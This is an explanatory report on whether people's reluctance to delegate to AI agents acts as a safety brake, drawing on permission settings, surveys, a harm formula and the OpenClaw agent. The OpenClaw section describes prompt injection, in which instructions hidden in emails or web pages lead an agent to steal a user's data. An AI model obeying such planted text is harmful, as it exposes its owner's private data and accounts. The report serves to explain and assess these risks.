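# Does users' reluctance to delegate slow the deployment of risky AI agents?

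## What it would take for reluctance to work as a safety measure

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions. It can run a command on a computer, send a message or pay a bill, whereas a chatbot would only explain how. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the AI company's Claude models, relies on nearly the same definition. An agent's actions depend partly on its model's capabilities and partly on what people allow. Some people hand over a whole task and come back for the result, while others want only advice or insist on approving each step.

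Delegation means letting an agent act instead of doing the task or each step oneself. Reluctance is unwillingness to delegate even though an agent is available and could do the task. It loses business for companies that sell agents, but it may also prevent accidents, since an agent cannot delete a customer database it was never given access to. This protection is unplanned and needs no law or technical breakthrough. It would be an odd safety measure, though, because it exists only in people's habits and feelings, which can change quickly.

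### How people set an agent's freedom

The controls are most explicit in agents that write software. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, set its sandbox and its approval policy separately, according to *Sandbox*, a page of the product's documentation. The sandbox enforces limits on which files and network connections the agent can reach. In read-only mode, the agent can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In workspace-write mode, it can edit files in the project folder and run routine commands there. Full access removes the limits. The approval policy determines whether the agent must stop and ask before any command outside a trusted set, only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox's limits, or never.

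Such a request is a permission prompt, in which the user allows or refuses one action before the agent takes it. To avoid answering the same prompt repeatedly, the user can write a rule that allows or forbids a whole class of commands. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar range of settings, listed in Anthropic's *Permission modes*. In plan mode, the agent reads files and proposes changes without making them. In manual mode, it asks before most edits, commands and network requests. A less strict mode lets it edit files in the project folder without asking. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions instead of the user. Bypass mode removes almost all checks, but rules that forbid an action still apply.

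Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug in an online shop and write to the customer who reported it. With read-only access, the agent finds the bug and describes a repair, and the programmer makes the repair and writes the email. With permission prompts, the agent proposes the edit, the test run and the email one at a time, and waits for approval before each. A standing rule might let it run the tests without asking but forbid it to change the live site. With no prompts at all, the agent sends the email before the programmer sees it.

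Unlike a prompt, which protects only the user who reads it, a sandbox that keeps the agent out of the payment system works whether or not anyone is watching.

### Other reasons for low use

Low use of agents is easy to observe, but it is hard to tell whether reluctance is the cause. A firm may leave an agent unused because it costs too much, does the job badly, or has no job to do there. None of these is reluctance in the sense that matters here. A price cut would remove the first reason, a better model the second, and a new line of business the third.

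Law and security policy are harder to separate from users' reluctance, because they look like caution and often are, but the caution is someone else's. Anthropic says that in organisations that have applied Claude Code's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, sessions start in manual mode unless something else sets the mode. A developer there may be willing to skip the prompts. Administrators can also turn auto mode off for a whole company. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the company places similar limits on its own staff, requiring Codex to stay inside the sandbox and to get approval before it contacts unfamiliar internet domains. Much of the value of such limits is that they stay in place when users' attitudes change, so they shouldn't count as evidence that users' reluctance slows deployment.

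Inertia can also look like reluctance. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave an example in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in 2025. Almost a year after OpenAI first offered "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Use rose sharply after GPT-5 introduced a switch that chose the model automatically. It seems unlikely that the other 99% had considered the thinking models and decided against them. Similarly, Claude Code required manual approval by default when Anthropic collected its data, so a user who approved every step may have been wary or may never have opened the settings.

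A rule of thumb for identifying reluctance is to ask what would have to change before the person delegated. If a change in price, quality, law, employer policy or default settings would be enough, something other than reluctance was holding delegation back. The person is reluctant if they would still refuse with all of those in place.

### The claim, and its closest published version

The strongest version of the claim is that people who delegate risk their own money, files and reputation, so they have a reason to be careful even without regulation. They start with trivial tasks, watch what happens, and give the agent more freedom as it proves reliable. Failures are therefore small, and other users hear about them, so people find out which agents are dangerous before giving any of them much power. Use lags behind ability, a gap Anthropic calls a "deployment overhang". This gives developers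 time to fix faults and governments time to act. Users don't need to understand AI for this to work, as long as they prefer that someone else go first.

Nobody seems to have defended quite that claim at length. The closest argument is in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which argues that AI will transform the economy over decades because new capabilities have to be turned into products, people have to adopt those products, and organisations and laws have to adjust. Where mistakes have serious consequences, safety concerns slow each of these steps further.

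Their main evidence is their own survey of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child welfare. Most used simple statistical techniques that were decades old, and none used the newer methods behind today's AI. They also describe a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool had partly been predicting a diagnosis that someone had already made. They argue that experiences like this give institutions good reason to be slow.

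The essay also contains something close to the idea that trust is earned gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and breaks traffic laws or steals to do it. They argue that its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with an important decision. They see this as a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology rather than as luck.

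The argument there is mainly about organisations, and users' feelings play a small part in it. The two men write that speed limits in dangerous fields often come from regulation, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the EU's AI Act. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a summary that both men checked in draft, says safety slows adoption through existing law, new regulation, consumer preference, and companies' fear of liability and backlash. Of these, only consumer preference includes users' reluctance, and it covers much else too.

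Two points in the essay count against reluctance as a safeguard. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that consumers find it hard to judge whether a product is safe, and that unregulated markets, from steamboats to meatpacking, have often rewarded dangerous firms as a result. People who cannot judge safety will have trouble knowing which agents to be reluctant about. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that having a human approve every action would work well. They argue that this loses most of the benefit of automation, so the human either approves actions without checking them or loses out to a competitor with a less safe system.

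### The objection from the least cautious

The best-known reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. It contends that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most conservative actors, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. A hospital that buys a sepsis predictor has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff, but a doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion can just open a browser tab. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions having any say in it. In this view, the adopters who matter most are the AI companies themselves, the government and the military, and if those three move fast, slow adoption elsewhere makes little difference.

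Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer point by point because they thought the two sides were talking past each other, but they did respond in part. In AI as Normal Technology, they distinguish deployment, which makes a capability available, from diffusion, which is people using it for something that matters. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, though often for chores such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They say malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation are obstacles to doctors going further and handing their judgement over to AI entirely.

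Neither side explains the large gap between 76% and 12%, but it may not matter much for the question of delegation. A doctor who asks a chatbot for an opinion and then decides is taking advice rather than delegating, and neither figure shows how many doctors would let an agent order the drug.

They answer the competitive part of the objection by arguing that races to the bottom are an old problem with a known solution, and that the race stops once regulation makes companies bear the cost of their accidents. Their example is self-driving taxis, where the aggressive company Cruise lost its licence and fell behind the more careful Waymo. This shows that the boldest firm doesn't always set the pace. But the decisive event was a regulator taking away Cruise's licence, which wary passengers could not have done.

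This leaves the three actors that the AI Futures Project named. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. On AI companies, they hold that the risks come mainly from deployment, not development, and that obstacles outside the laboratory will limit even an AI that improves itself. That reply is weaker if a company's use of agents in its own research is already a risky deployment. They later conceded, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Users' reluctance does not stop people who intend harm, and Narayanan and Kapoor's case about attackers relies instead on the strength of society's defences.

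A later critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), adds that slow adoption by institutions reflects the institutions, not the technology they adopt. That seems right, and it matters especially for the claim about reluctance. If a hospital's purchasing committee is what delays deployment, it won't delay a product that doesn't need its approval.

### A formula for expected harm

Whether reluctance makes people safer depends on more than how much they delegate. A simple formula keeps the parts separate:

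expected harm = actions delegated × chance that an action is dangerous × (1 − catch rate) × damage per action

The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer, human or automated, stops before they take effect. Damage per action is the average damage from the dangerous actions that get through. If a reviewer stops many minor mistakes but misses the ruinous ones, damage per action will be high even though the catch rate is good.

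The following numbers are invented. A company lets its agents take 1,000 actions a week, of which 10 (1%) are dangerous. Staff catch half of the dangerous ones. The other five cause accidents that cost $1,000 each, or $5,000 a week in total. The table shows what can happen when delegation doubles.

| Situation | Actions per week | Chance of danger | Catch rate | Accidents | Harm per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
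| Starting point | 1,000 | 1% | 50% | 5 | $5,000 |
| Delegation doubles, staff stop reading prompts | 2,000 | 1% | 20% | 16 | $16,000 |
| Delegation doubles, checking stays the same | 2,000 | 1% | 50% | 10 | $10,000 |
| Delegation doubles, checking improves | 2,000 | 1% | 75% | 5 | $5,000 |
| Delegation doubles, checking improves a lot | 2,000 | 1% | 90% | 2 | $2,000 |
| Delegation doubles, checking improves, new tasks are riskier | 2,000 | 2% | 75% | 10 | $10,000 |

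If delegation doubles, the share of dangerous actions that slip through has to halve to keep harm level. The catch rate would have to rise from 50% to 75%, for example, or from 90% to 95%. So a product that replaces prompts with a better reviewer can leave its users safer even if they delegate far more. It can also triple the damage, and delegation figures alone wouldn't show which had happened.

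Reluctance enters the formula in two places, because a wary user delegates less and reads the prompts more carefully. When wariness fades, users tend to start delegating more and reading less carefully at the same time, since people check less once a machine has mostly been right. The second row of the table shows the result.

Few real values are available for the formula. Anthropic examined 998,481 actions that agents took through its developer interface and used Claude to classify them. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human who approves actions. Neither number can go directly into the formula, because most irreversible actions are harmless (an email to a customer, for example) and the existence of a safeguard doesn't show how often it works. Still, a small share can be a large number of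 actions, since 0.8% of that sample is about 8,000.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn against inventing probabilities for AI catastrophes, because there is no record of similar events to base them on and forecasters' guesses differ by orders of magnitude. Their warning applies here too, at least to the worst outcomes. For everyday accidents such as deleted files and mistaken payments, incident records could eventually be used to estimate probabilities. Until then, the formula is useful mainly for working out whether harm rises or falls.

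### Three tests

Reluctance works as a safety measure only if it passes three tests, and each of them corresponds to something in the formula.

1. It must reduce what people delegate. An opinion poll full of distrust is no evidence if the same people click "allow". Nor is one firm's restraint, if a bolder competitor takes over the work and runs it through agents anyway.
2. It must fall mainly on the dangerous actions. Suppose the company in the example halves its delegation by withholding 500 harmless actions. All ten dangerous ones remain, now among 500, and the weekly harm is still $5,000. Had it withheld only those ten, it would have kept 99% of the convenience and had no accidents.
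3. It must last until someone has shown that the agent is safe. "Shown" means tests or incident records that people other than the seller can check. If the company waits ten weeks before it starts, it avoids $50,000 of damage. If the agent is no better in week eleven, every later week costs what it would have cost anyway. If the developer has used the time to cut the chance of danger to 0.1%, each later week costs $500.

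To work as a safety measure, reluctance has to apply to dangerous actions. This is probably the requirement that people underrate, because being reluctant feels protective whether or not the action is dangerous.

### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

The formula also leaves out that reluctance can cause harm as well as prevent it. When a person declines to delegate a task, it usually still needs doing, so someone does it by hand, with mistakes of their own, or it goes undone. Researchers who study automation agreed on terms for this long before AI agents existed.

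*Humans and Automation* (1997), by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, uses "misuse" to mean excessive reliance on automation, not malicious use, and "disuse" to mean neglecting or underusing it. A pilot who stops watching the instruments because the autopilot has always worked is misusing it. Disuse includes switching off an alarm because it keeps sounding for nothing, and Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common cause. Doctors who have learned to ignore Epic's sepsis warnings would be an example. Public wariness can also produce disuse on a national scale. The backlash against nuclear power, which Narayanan and Kapoor mention, held the technology back in many countries, and whether that made anyone safer depends on which energy sources those countries used instead.

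*Trust in Automation* (John Lee and Katrina See, 2004) describes trust as calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse. The paper also defines two other properties of trust, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust varies with a system's ability, so someone whose trust has poor resolution feels much the same about an excellent system and a mediocre one. Specificity is the degree to which trust applies to a particular function and moment rather than to the whole machine.

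Reluctance that passed all three tests would be calibrated distrust with good resolution and high specificity. A person who had it would let an agent sort holiday photographs but not move money. She would change her mind about the money after seeing a record of how the agent handles payments, but not after a year of well-sorted photographs.

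## Shoppers and companies that let agents advise but not act

Many people would let an agent sort their photographs but not move their money. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, most respondents welcomed help with searching and comparing, but fewer than one in ten would let an agent buy whatever it judged best without asking them. Large American companies seem to make a similar distinction between letting agents read records and letting them change records. This reluctance might work as a safety measure, but it is hard to tell how much it has slowed deployment, because for much of that time agents had few shops to buy from.

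### What people say they would allow

The most reliable figures are about a year old. They come from Consumer Reports, a non-profit consumer group that sells no agent or payment service. For its *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), the research organisation NORC questioned 4,073 US adults from a panel of randomly selected households in September and October 2025. NORC explained what an agent was, then asked how comfortable people would be with one doing five financial tasks "without needing your approval each time". More than half were uncomfortable with each task, from 56% for switching to cheaper insurance or credit to 74% for applying for a loan or credit card. For buying routine goods that were running low, the figure was 64%.

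Almost none of the people who gave these opinions had tried what they were asked about. Only 1% said they had used a financial service in which AI acted for them without fixed rules, and most of those described ordinary automation, such as overdraft protection.

Conjointly, a market research firm in Sydney, asked 1,442 Australians in October 2026 which of ten everyday tasks they would let an agent do without checking with them first. Half chose none, as Laguilles (2026) reported in *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds*. A quarter would let an agent add items to a shopping list. The share was 17% for managing a calendar, 8% for booking flights or holidays, and 7% for making a purchase. Among Americans who answered the same questions, 40% chose none.

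*US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,026 US adults by SEON, which sells fraud detection. In the survey, 68% said they used an agent at least once a week for a personal task. But half were uncomfortable with an agent using their card details, even for a purchase they had asked for, and only 15% would share financial information with one.

Signicat, a Norwegian company that sells digital identity checks, found a similar split in a European survey. *Consumers not ready for AI to make purchases on their behalf* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 65% welcomed AI help with tasks such as finding information and filling in forms, while 69% were uncomfortable letting AI make purchases. Only 19% would trust it with a small purchase, and 8% with an expensive one. The 4,050 respondents lived in nine European countries and had all applied for a financial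 product in the past year, according to the Taiwanese news report *歐洲最新調查：近七成消費者拒絕AI代客結帳* (蕃新聞, 2026). They were probably more used to managing money online than most people.

The consulting firm Accenture ran the largest survey, of 25,590 consumers in 16 countries, in January 2026. *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026) sorts the answers by how much the agent does alone, from carrying out an instruction to choosing and buying within a budget without approval. PYMNTS Intelligence's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026) reports a comparable survey, commissioned by Visa, of 5,241 people in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. In it, 35% of respondents said they would give an agent access to their saved payment details.

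Arranged by how much freedom the agent gets, the answers fit together better than the headlines suggest.

| What the agent would do | Share who would allow it | Who answered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out a specific instruction, such as returning shoes | 74% | 16 countries | Wright and colleagues |
| Search for and compare products | 56% | US, Brazil, UAE | PYMNTS Intelligence |
| Choose a product within limits, with the user approving payment | 32% | 16 countries | Wright and colleagues |
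| Make a small purchase | 19% | Nine European countries | Gibson |
| Choose and buy within limits, without approval | 9% | 16 countries | Wright and colleagues |
| Make an expensive purchase | 8% | Nine European countries | Gibson |
| Make a purchase without checking first | 7% | Australia | Laguilles |
| Shop with full autonomy | 6% | US, Brazil, UAE | PYMNTS Intelligence |

### Why the figures differ

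Whether users keep the final say explains most of the variation in how many accept an agent's help. About a third or more accept it when they keep the final say, but fewer than 10% do when they give it up, except for small purchases.

Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In the Consumer Reports survey, about a quarter of Americans were comfortable with an agent restocking routine goods without approval, more than three times the share of Australians who would let one make a purchase. Part of the gap may reflect national differences, but the questions also differ. Restocking household supplies sounds safer than making "a purchase", and saying you are comfortable with an idea is less of a commitment than giving permission.

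SEON's 68% is hard to believe if "agent" means software that takes actions. A year earlier, Consumer Reports found that only 55% of Americans had typed a request into any AI tool in the previous three months. Many of SEON's weekly users were probably thinking of a chatbot. If so, the 68% is weak evidence about delegation, and the discomfort about card details came largely from people who had never given them to an agent.

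Some high figures for trust in shopping agents cover only people who already plan to use AI. TechRepublic's *Black Friday Sees Surge in AI-Assisted Shopping in UK* reported that 22% of the adults surveyed planned to use AI for their Christmas shopping, and that 85% of that group would trust it to place orders and pay automatically. People who both planned to use AI and would trust it to do this were therefore about 19% of the adults surveyed.

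Reluctance also varies widely by country. In the survey for Visa, 31% of Americans said they would never let an agent order for them, compared with 12% of Brazilians and 9% of people in the Emirates. An average across countries therefore depends heavily on which ones the sponsor picked.

Nearly all the sponsors sell something related. Companies that sell fraud detection, identity checks or payment processing benefit from finding that people are afraid but a safeguard would reassure them. Visa reported that 23% of US consumers trusted generative AI to handle payments for them, and that the share rose to 61% if Visa secured the transaction. Accenture, by contrast, advises retailers on preparing for agents, so it gains if they expect agents soon. Its report opens with the finding that 74% of consumers would trust a personal agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them, but the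 next paragraph adds that only 9% would let the agent finish the job alone. The low figures are more believable because a firm with an interest in finding eager customers found so few.

### What happened when people could buy inside ChatGPT

People may use agents more or less than they predict in surveys. In a survey of more than 5,000 consumers reported by Business Wire (2025), 70% were at least somewhat comfortable with an agent buying for them, but only 13% had ever completed a purchase after an AI assistant referred them to it.

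The best-known commercial trial was OpenAI's Instant Checkout, which launched in the United States in September 2025. Shoppers described what they wanted, ChatGPT suggested products, and shoppers confirmed the delivery details and paid without leaving the chat (Modern Retail, *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout*, 2026). Walmart offered about 200,000 products this way from November. *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026) reports that these shoppers were about a third as likely to buy as those who clicked through to Walmart's own site. Walmart ended the pilot and instead put its own assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT, with Walmart's system handling payment.

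OpenAI removed Instant Checkout on 4 March 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. Search Engine Land reported that OpenAI had found that people researched products in ChatGPT but did not complete purchases there.

Instant Checkout was a poor test of reluctance to delegate, because the shopper still confirmed and paid for every order. People who passed it up may have preferred a website that already had their address and let them fill a basket. Reluctance may still have played some part, as the surveys suggested. PYMNTS's *Shoppers Trust Banks Over Retailers to Let AI Buy* reports that 58% of people who used AI inside a shop's app or website preferred to browse with it and then complete the purchase themselves.

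Shoppers also had few shops to choose from. Shopify runs online shops for a vast number of merchants, but its president said in March that only around a dozen of them were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. That is too few to conclude that shoppers were refusing the service.

Orders through AI shopping on Shopify have since grown to 15 times their earlier level, according to Jarboe's *Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part* (2026), though they may still be few because they started from a very small number. An AI app's popularity is also a poor guide to whether users will delegate to it. Meta's AI app Muse reached the top of Apple's app chart ten days after its launch, but PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Tops ChatGPT as AI Agents Head for Checkout* (2026) expected a harder contest to persuade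 users to hand over their passwords, inbox and payment method.

OpenAI tried again on 13 November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents choose and buy products. Users link a credit card and approve transactions with a biometric check, such as a fingerprint or face scan, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Slashdot's *ChatGPT's New Wallet Lets AI Agents Shop For You* (2026) reported that at first only a limited number of US subscribers to the expensive Pro plan could use it. The approval step is roughly what respondents had been asking for. As with other permission prompts, its value depends on whether people still check each order after approving many good ones.

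### Companies that let agents look things up

Companies have had more chance to use agents than shoppers have, so their restraint is more informative. In May 2026, PYMNTS, a publisher that covers the payments industry, surveyed 60 senior technology executives at US companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reported that every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited agents to look-up access, which lets an agent retrieve a supplier's contract but not amend it or pay the invoice. None of the companies allowed fully autonomous action. Among retailers, 5% let agents act with a person's approval, and the other 15% of construction firms gave agents no access at all.

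Sixty companies is a small sample. If they were split evenly between the three sectors, the 5% of retailers was a single company. Still, it takes fewer respondents to establish a nearly unanimous result than a close one. The firms' caution about agents also did not extend to AI in general. Wholesalers had the most uniform restrictions on agents but also used AI most widely, in 35 of the 75 tasks that PYMNTS tracked. Their most common uses were drafting contracts and proposals and detecting security threats.

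Similarly, a survey by Harvard Business Review and Workato, a company that sells automation software, found that only 6% of companies fully trusted agents with core business processes, but 86% planned to invest more in them. Full trust is a high standard, and many managers wouldn't say they fully trust their own staff. The investment figure is more useful, because companies that had given up on agents would be unlikely to plan to spend more on them.

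Employees don't always keep to what executives permit. An employee whose company offers only a look-up agent can copy a customer list from it into an agent on her personal account, which can then email everyone on the list. Her employer would still truthfully report that it offers only look-up access. The doctors who took ChatGPT's advice on clinical decisions without involving their institutions did something similar, though we can't tell from their example how many employees let unapproved agents act. Some companies have had to ban OpenClaw, an agent that anyone can install, which suggests that they didn't expect staff to ask first.

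A company's restraint therefore protects the systems the company controls, such as a payment system the agent has no password for, but it does much less to protect information that employees can read.

### How much of this is reluctance

Fear of agents is part of the explanation. The research firm Forrester surveyed online adults in the United States, Britain and Canada in April 2026. According to its *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents*, three quarters were uncomfortable with an agent completing a purchase and paying by itself, even if they could set spending limits and rules beforehand. They worried about losing control, errors and who would be liable for them, how agents make decisions, and their data. A lower price wouldn't settle these worries, because they are about delegation itself.

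Some shoppers don't see the point of letting an agent pay for them. When the payments company Ecommpay surveyed 1,750 consumers in five European countries, only 13.9% wanted a shopping agent to complete purchases, even with their approval (Salivio, 2026, *Half of consumers mistrust AI agents with card details*). In a survey of 1,000 Australian online shoppers for PayPal and the software company Commerce, 63% were interested in an AI shopping tool, but only 4% wanted AI help when paying (Tarre, 2026, *Australians embrace AI shopping tools, not checkout*). Paying online already takes a few seconds, so someone who turns down help with it may not be worried at all, and a more useful agent could quickly change their mind.

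Technical failure is a third cause, though its importance is disputed. PYMNTS Intelligence argues that the main obstacle isn't technical, partly because 92% of acquirers, the firms that process card payments for shops, were confident they could adapt their systems. But that doesn't show they had adapted them, and the same research found that only 15% of merchants had product data in a form that agents could use. Jarboe describes tests by QAwerk, a software-testing company, in which shops' checkouts, product data and refunds were not ready for agents. If an agent gets stuck at the checkout, a shopper who was willing to delegate the purchase still ends up completing it by hand.

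At companies, it is hard to separate caution from rules. An employee limited to look-up access is following a rule, whatever she thinks of agents. The executive who set the rule may well be reluctant, but could also be responding to an auditor, an insurer or a customer contract, and the access figures alone aren't enough to tell which. Lack of suitable infrastructure seems a weak explanation, since the restriction held even at firms that PYMNTS judged able to go further. Poor returns don't fit well either, since many firms plan to invest more.

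Consumer Reports came closest to asking what would have to change before people delegated. It asked which safeguards from a list would make respondents more comfortable with agents making financial decisions for them. The most popular was being able to reach a human who could stop the agent, at 47%, followed by approving each action, at 45%. A quarter said that nothing would make them comfortable. In the SEON survey, 23% said that nothing would increase their trust, and in the one for Visa, 26% said no conditions would win them over. These three figures are similar even though the surveys' sponsors have different interests. They suggest that about a quarter of people would not delegate under any conditions, while most of the rest could be persuaded, though not always by better safety.

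### Money, deletion and private data

Companies' reluctance seems to have prevented more delegation than shoppers' has. The firms in the PYMNTS survey used AI for dozens of tasks but still did not let it act, so they almost certainly delegated less than they could have. Shoppers may have done the same, but a shortage of merchants and clumsy checkouts would have kept purchases low anyway, so their reluctance has made little difference so far.

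Users' reluctance falls only partly on the dangerous actions. People do become warier when money is involved. PYMNTS's *Consumers Want AI to Shop With Them, Not for Them* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey in which demand for human oversight was greatest for payments, financial commitments and decisions that can't be reversed. Australians were more than three times as willing to hand over the shopping list as a purchase. But three quarters of them wouldn't hand over even the shopping list, where the worst outcome is probably a few unwanted groceries, so much of this reluctance makes shopping less convenient without preventing any harm.

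Among tasks that involve money, people don't seem to rank tasks by danger. The wrong insurance policy can leave a family without cover after a fire, a much greater harm than buying the wrong detergent. But Wright and colleagues found people most open to autonomous buying for insurance, telecoms and utilities, at 12.5%, compared with 8.6% for groceries and household goods and 7.0% for travel. People in the Consumer Reports survey were also less uncomfortable with an agent switching their insurance or credit than with one reordering household supplies.

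Wright and colleagues offer a convincing explanation, which is that people delegate chores and keep the choices that mean something to them. One person they interviewed in Hong Kong was happy to let an agent handle plane tickets but wanted to choose the seat, even though a ticket for the wrong day does far more damage than a middle seat. People are relatively willing to delegate choosing insurance because it is tedious, but how tedious a task is doesn't indicate how much harm a mistake would do.

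Users protect their private data less consistently than their money. In the SEON survey, 15% would share financial information with an agent, but 38% would share their location and 34% their calendar, which together reveal when a house is empty. In the survey for Visa, 20% would never give a shop's AI features access to their payment data, and 18% refused access to their shopping data. Access to an inbox may be more dangerous than access to either, because whoever controls the inbox can reset the passwords to most of a person's other accounts.

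Deletion hardly comes up in surveys about shopping and banking, although a deleted folder can be harder to recover than a disputed card payment. The companies' limit works better here than the shoppers', because look-up access rules out both deletion and payment without anyone having to judge which actions are dangerous. Its weakness is private data, since an agent that can read confidential records is already past the most important barrier to leaking them.

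There is also little sign that reluctance would last until agents were shown to be safe. Wholesale firms were the most uniform in limiting agents to look-ups, but they were also the most likely to name semi-autonomous AI as their goal for the next five years. Among consumers, 44% told Consumer Reports that full reimbursement for an agent's mistakes would make them more comfortable, while 39% named testing for accuracy. Reimbursement gives the company that pays a reason to make its agent safer, but it takes away one of the user's reasons to be careful. The strongest version of the claim about reluctance depends on people risking their own money, which most don't expect to do. Only 6% thought the consumer should bear most of the responsibility for a harmful financial decision that an agent made without specific approval.

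Some shoppers would also delegate to get a bargain. PYMNTS Intelligence reports that 61% of consumers would let an agent buy for them under the right conditions, though no single condition persuaded more than 22%. One of the most popular was the right to cancel within 24 hours. Another was the price falling below a level the shopper had set, which has no bearing on whether the agent is reliable.

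Habit may slow the adoption of agents. Forrester points out that although Apple Pay is convenient and secure, it took more than a decade before one in four US online adults had bought something with it in the past three months. If agents spread at that speed, developers would have years to fix the agents' faults. But habit delayed Apple Pay even though it was safe, so this kind of reluctance doesn't depend on risk, and people could overcome it just as easily for an unsafe product.

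Small successes could also make users less reluctant. In the Accenture survey, 31% said that trying cheap, low-risk purchases would make them more comfortable moving towards autonomous agents. That is a sensible way to begin, but ordering the right coffee ten times shows very little about how an agent would handle a mortgage application. Webster (2026), in *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?*, reports that pressure and experience with AI predict which consumers will hand over control first. People under pressure are also likely to have the least time to check what the agent did.

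## OpenClaw: an agent installed widely despite security warnings

In most surveys, fewer than one person in ten would let an agent buy things without asking first. Since November 2025, people that willing have been able to try OpenClaw, a free agent. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software developer, started it as a weekend project, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. It was first called Clawdbot, but Anthropic objected that the name was too close to Claude. It became Moltbot and, a few days later, OpenClaw, as Kaspersky's *Don’t get pinched* recounts.

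OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and uses a language model the user picks. The user sends a request through a chat app such as WhatsApp, and the agent works on the computer until it finishes. It can also start tasks unprompted, and it gains new abilities when the user installs "skills", add-ons that other people wrote. The code is open source, so anyone can copy and run it without signing a contract or asking a purchasing committee.

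### Why it needs so much access

To work as designed, the agent needs access to the computer's system files, the user's passwords, browser history and cookies, and every folder, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*. It also needs the command line, where it can run or delete almost anything. To move a flight, for example, it has to find the booking in the user's inbox, log in to the airline's website and pay the change fee. If it lacks the email account, the password or the card, the user has to do that step by hand. In *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026), Georgetown University researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer says that more access makes such agents more fun and more dangerous.

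Part of the danger is that strangers can hide instructions in an email or a web page, and language models can't reliably tell these from their owner's instructions. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, cites programmer Simon Willison's rule of thumb that an agent is open to data theft if it can read private data, takes in text from outsiders and can send messages out. An agent that handles email does all three. Removing its ability to send messages would make theft much harder, but would also prevent it from answering email.

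### How far it spread

No reliable count of OpenClaw's users seems to exist. The most quoted figure is its number of stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. A star is a one-click bookmark that doesn't require installing the software, and many people who install software never leave one. OpenClaw had over 85,000 stars when Palo Alto Networks published its warning on 29 January 2026. It had 200,000 in mid-February, according to Fort's *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, and GitHub listed about 388,000 on 26 August.

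OpenClaw itself claimed a far larger figure, 4.5 million "new claws" a week, in the post that introduced its foundation. It did not explain what it was counting. If each were a new user, the total would pass 100 million in under six months, which is hard to believe. The count may include reinstallations and short-lived copies.

Security companies instead count the installations they can reach from the open internet. OpenClaw is designed to stay on the local machine, as Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* points out, so a scan misses anyone who set it up properly. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* reported the first count from Censys, which sells internet scanning. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* covered a higher count that Censys' competitor SecurityScorecard published soon afterwards.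 An article on longform.social compares later counts from both companies, and *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies agents, cites the highest count of all.

| Date in 2026 | Exposed installations | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late January | Nearly 1,000, all without a login | Kaspersky |
| 31 January | More than 21,000 | eSecurity Planet |
| February | 40,214 | Infosecurity Magazine |
| February (peak) | 135,000 | longform.social |
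| Late March | About 500,000 | *ASTELD* |
| 31 March | 63,070 | longform.social |

The table shows that at least tens of thousands of installations were open to strangers. It can't show a trend, because the two counts from late March differ by a factor of eight, so the counting method affects the result more than the date does.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the exposed installations were heavily concentrated at cloud and hosting providers, so not all of them were on somebody's main computer. Some may belong to users who were trying to be careful, since Kaspersky had advised people who insisted on trying OpenClaw to put it on a spare machine or a rented server. An otherwise empty rented server poses little risk, but the risk increases if its owner connects an inbox.

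### Warnings and growth, January to March 2026

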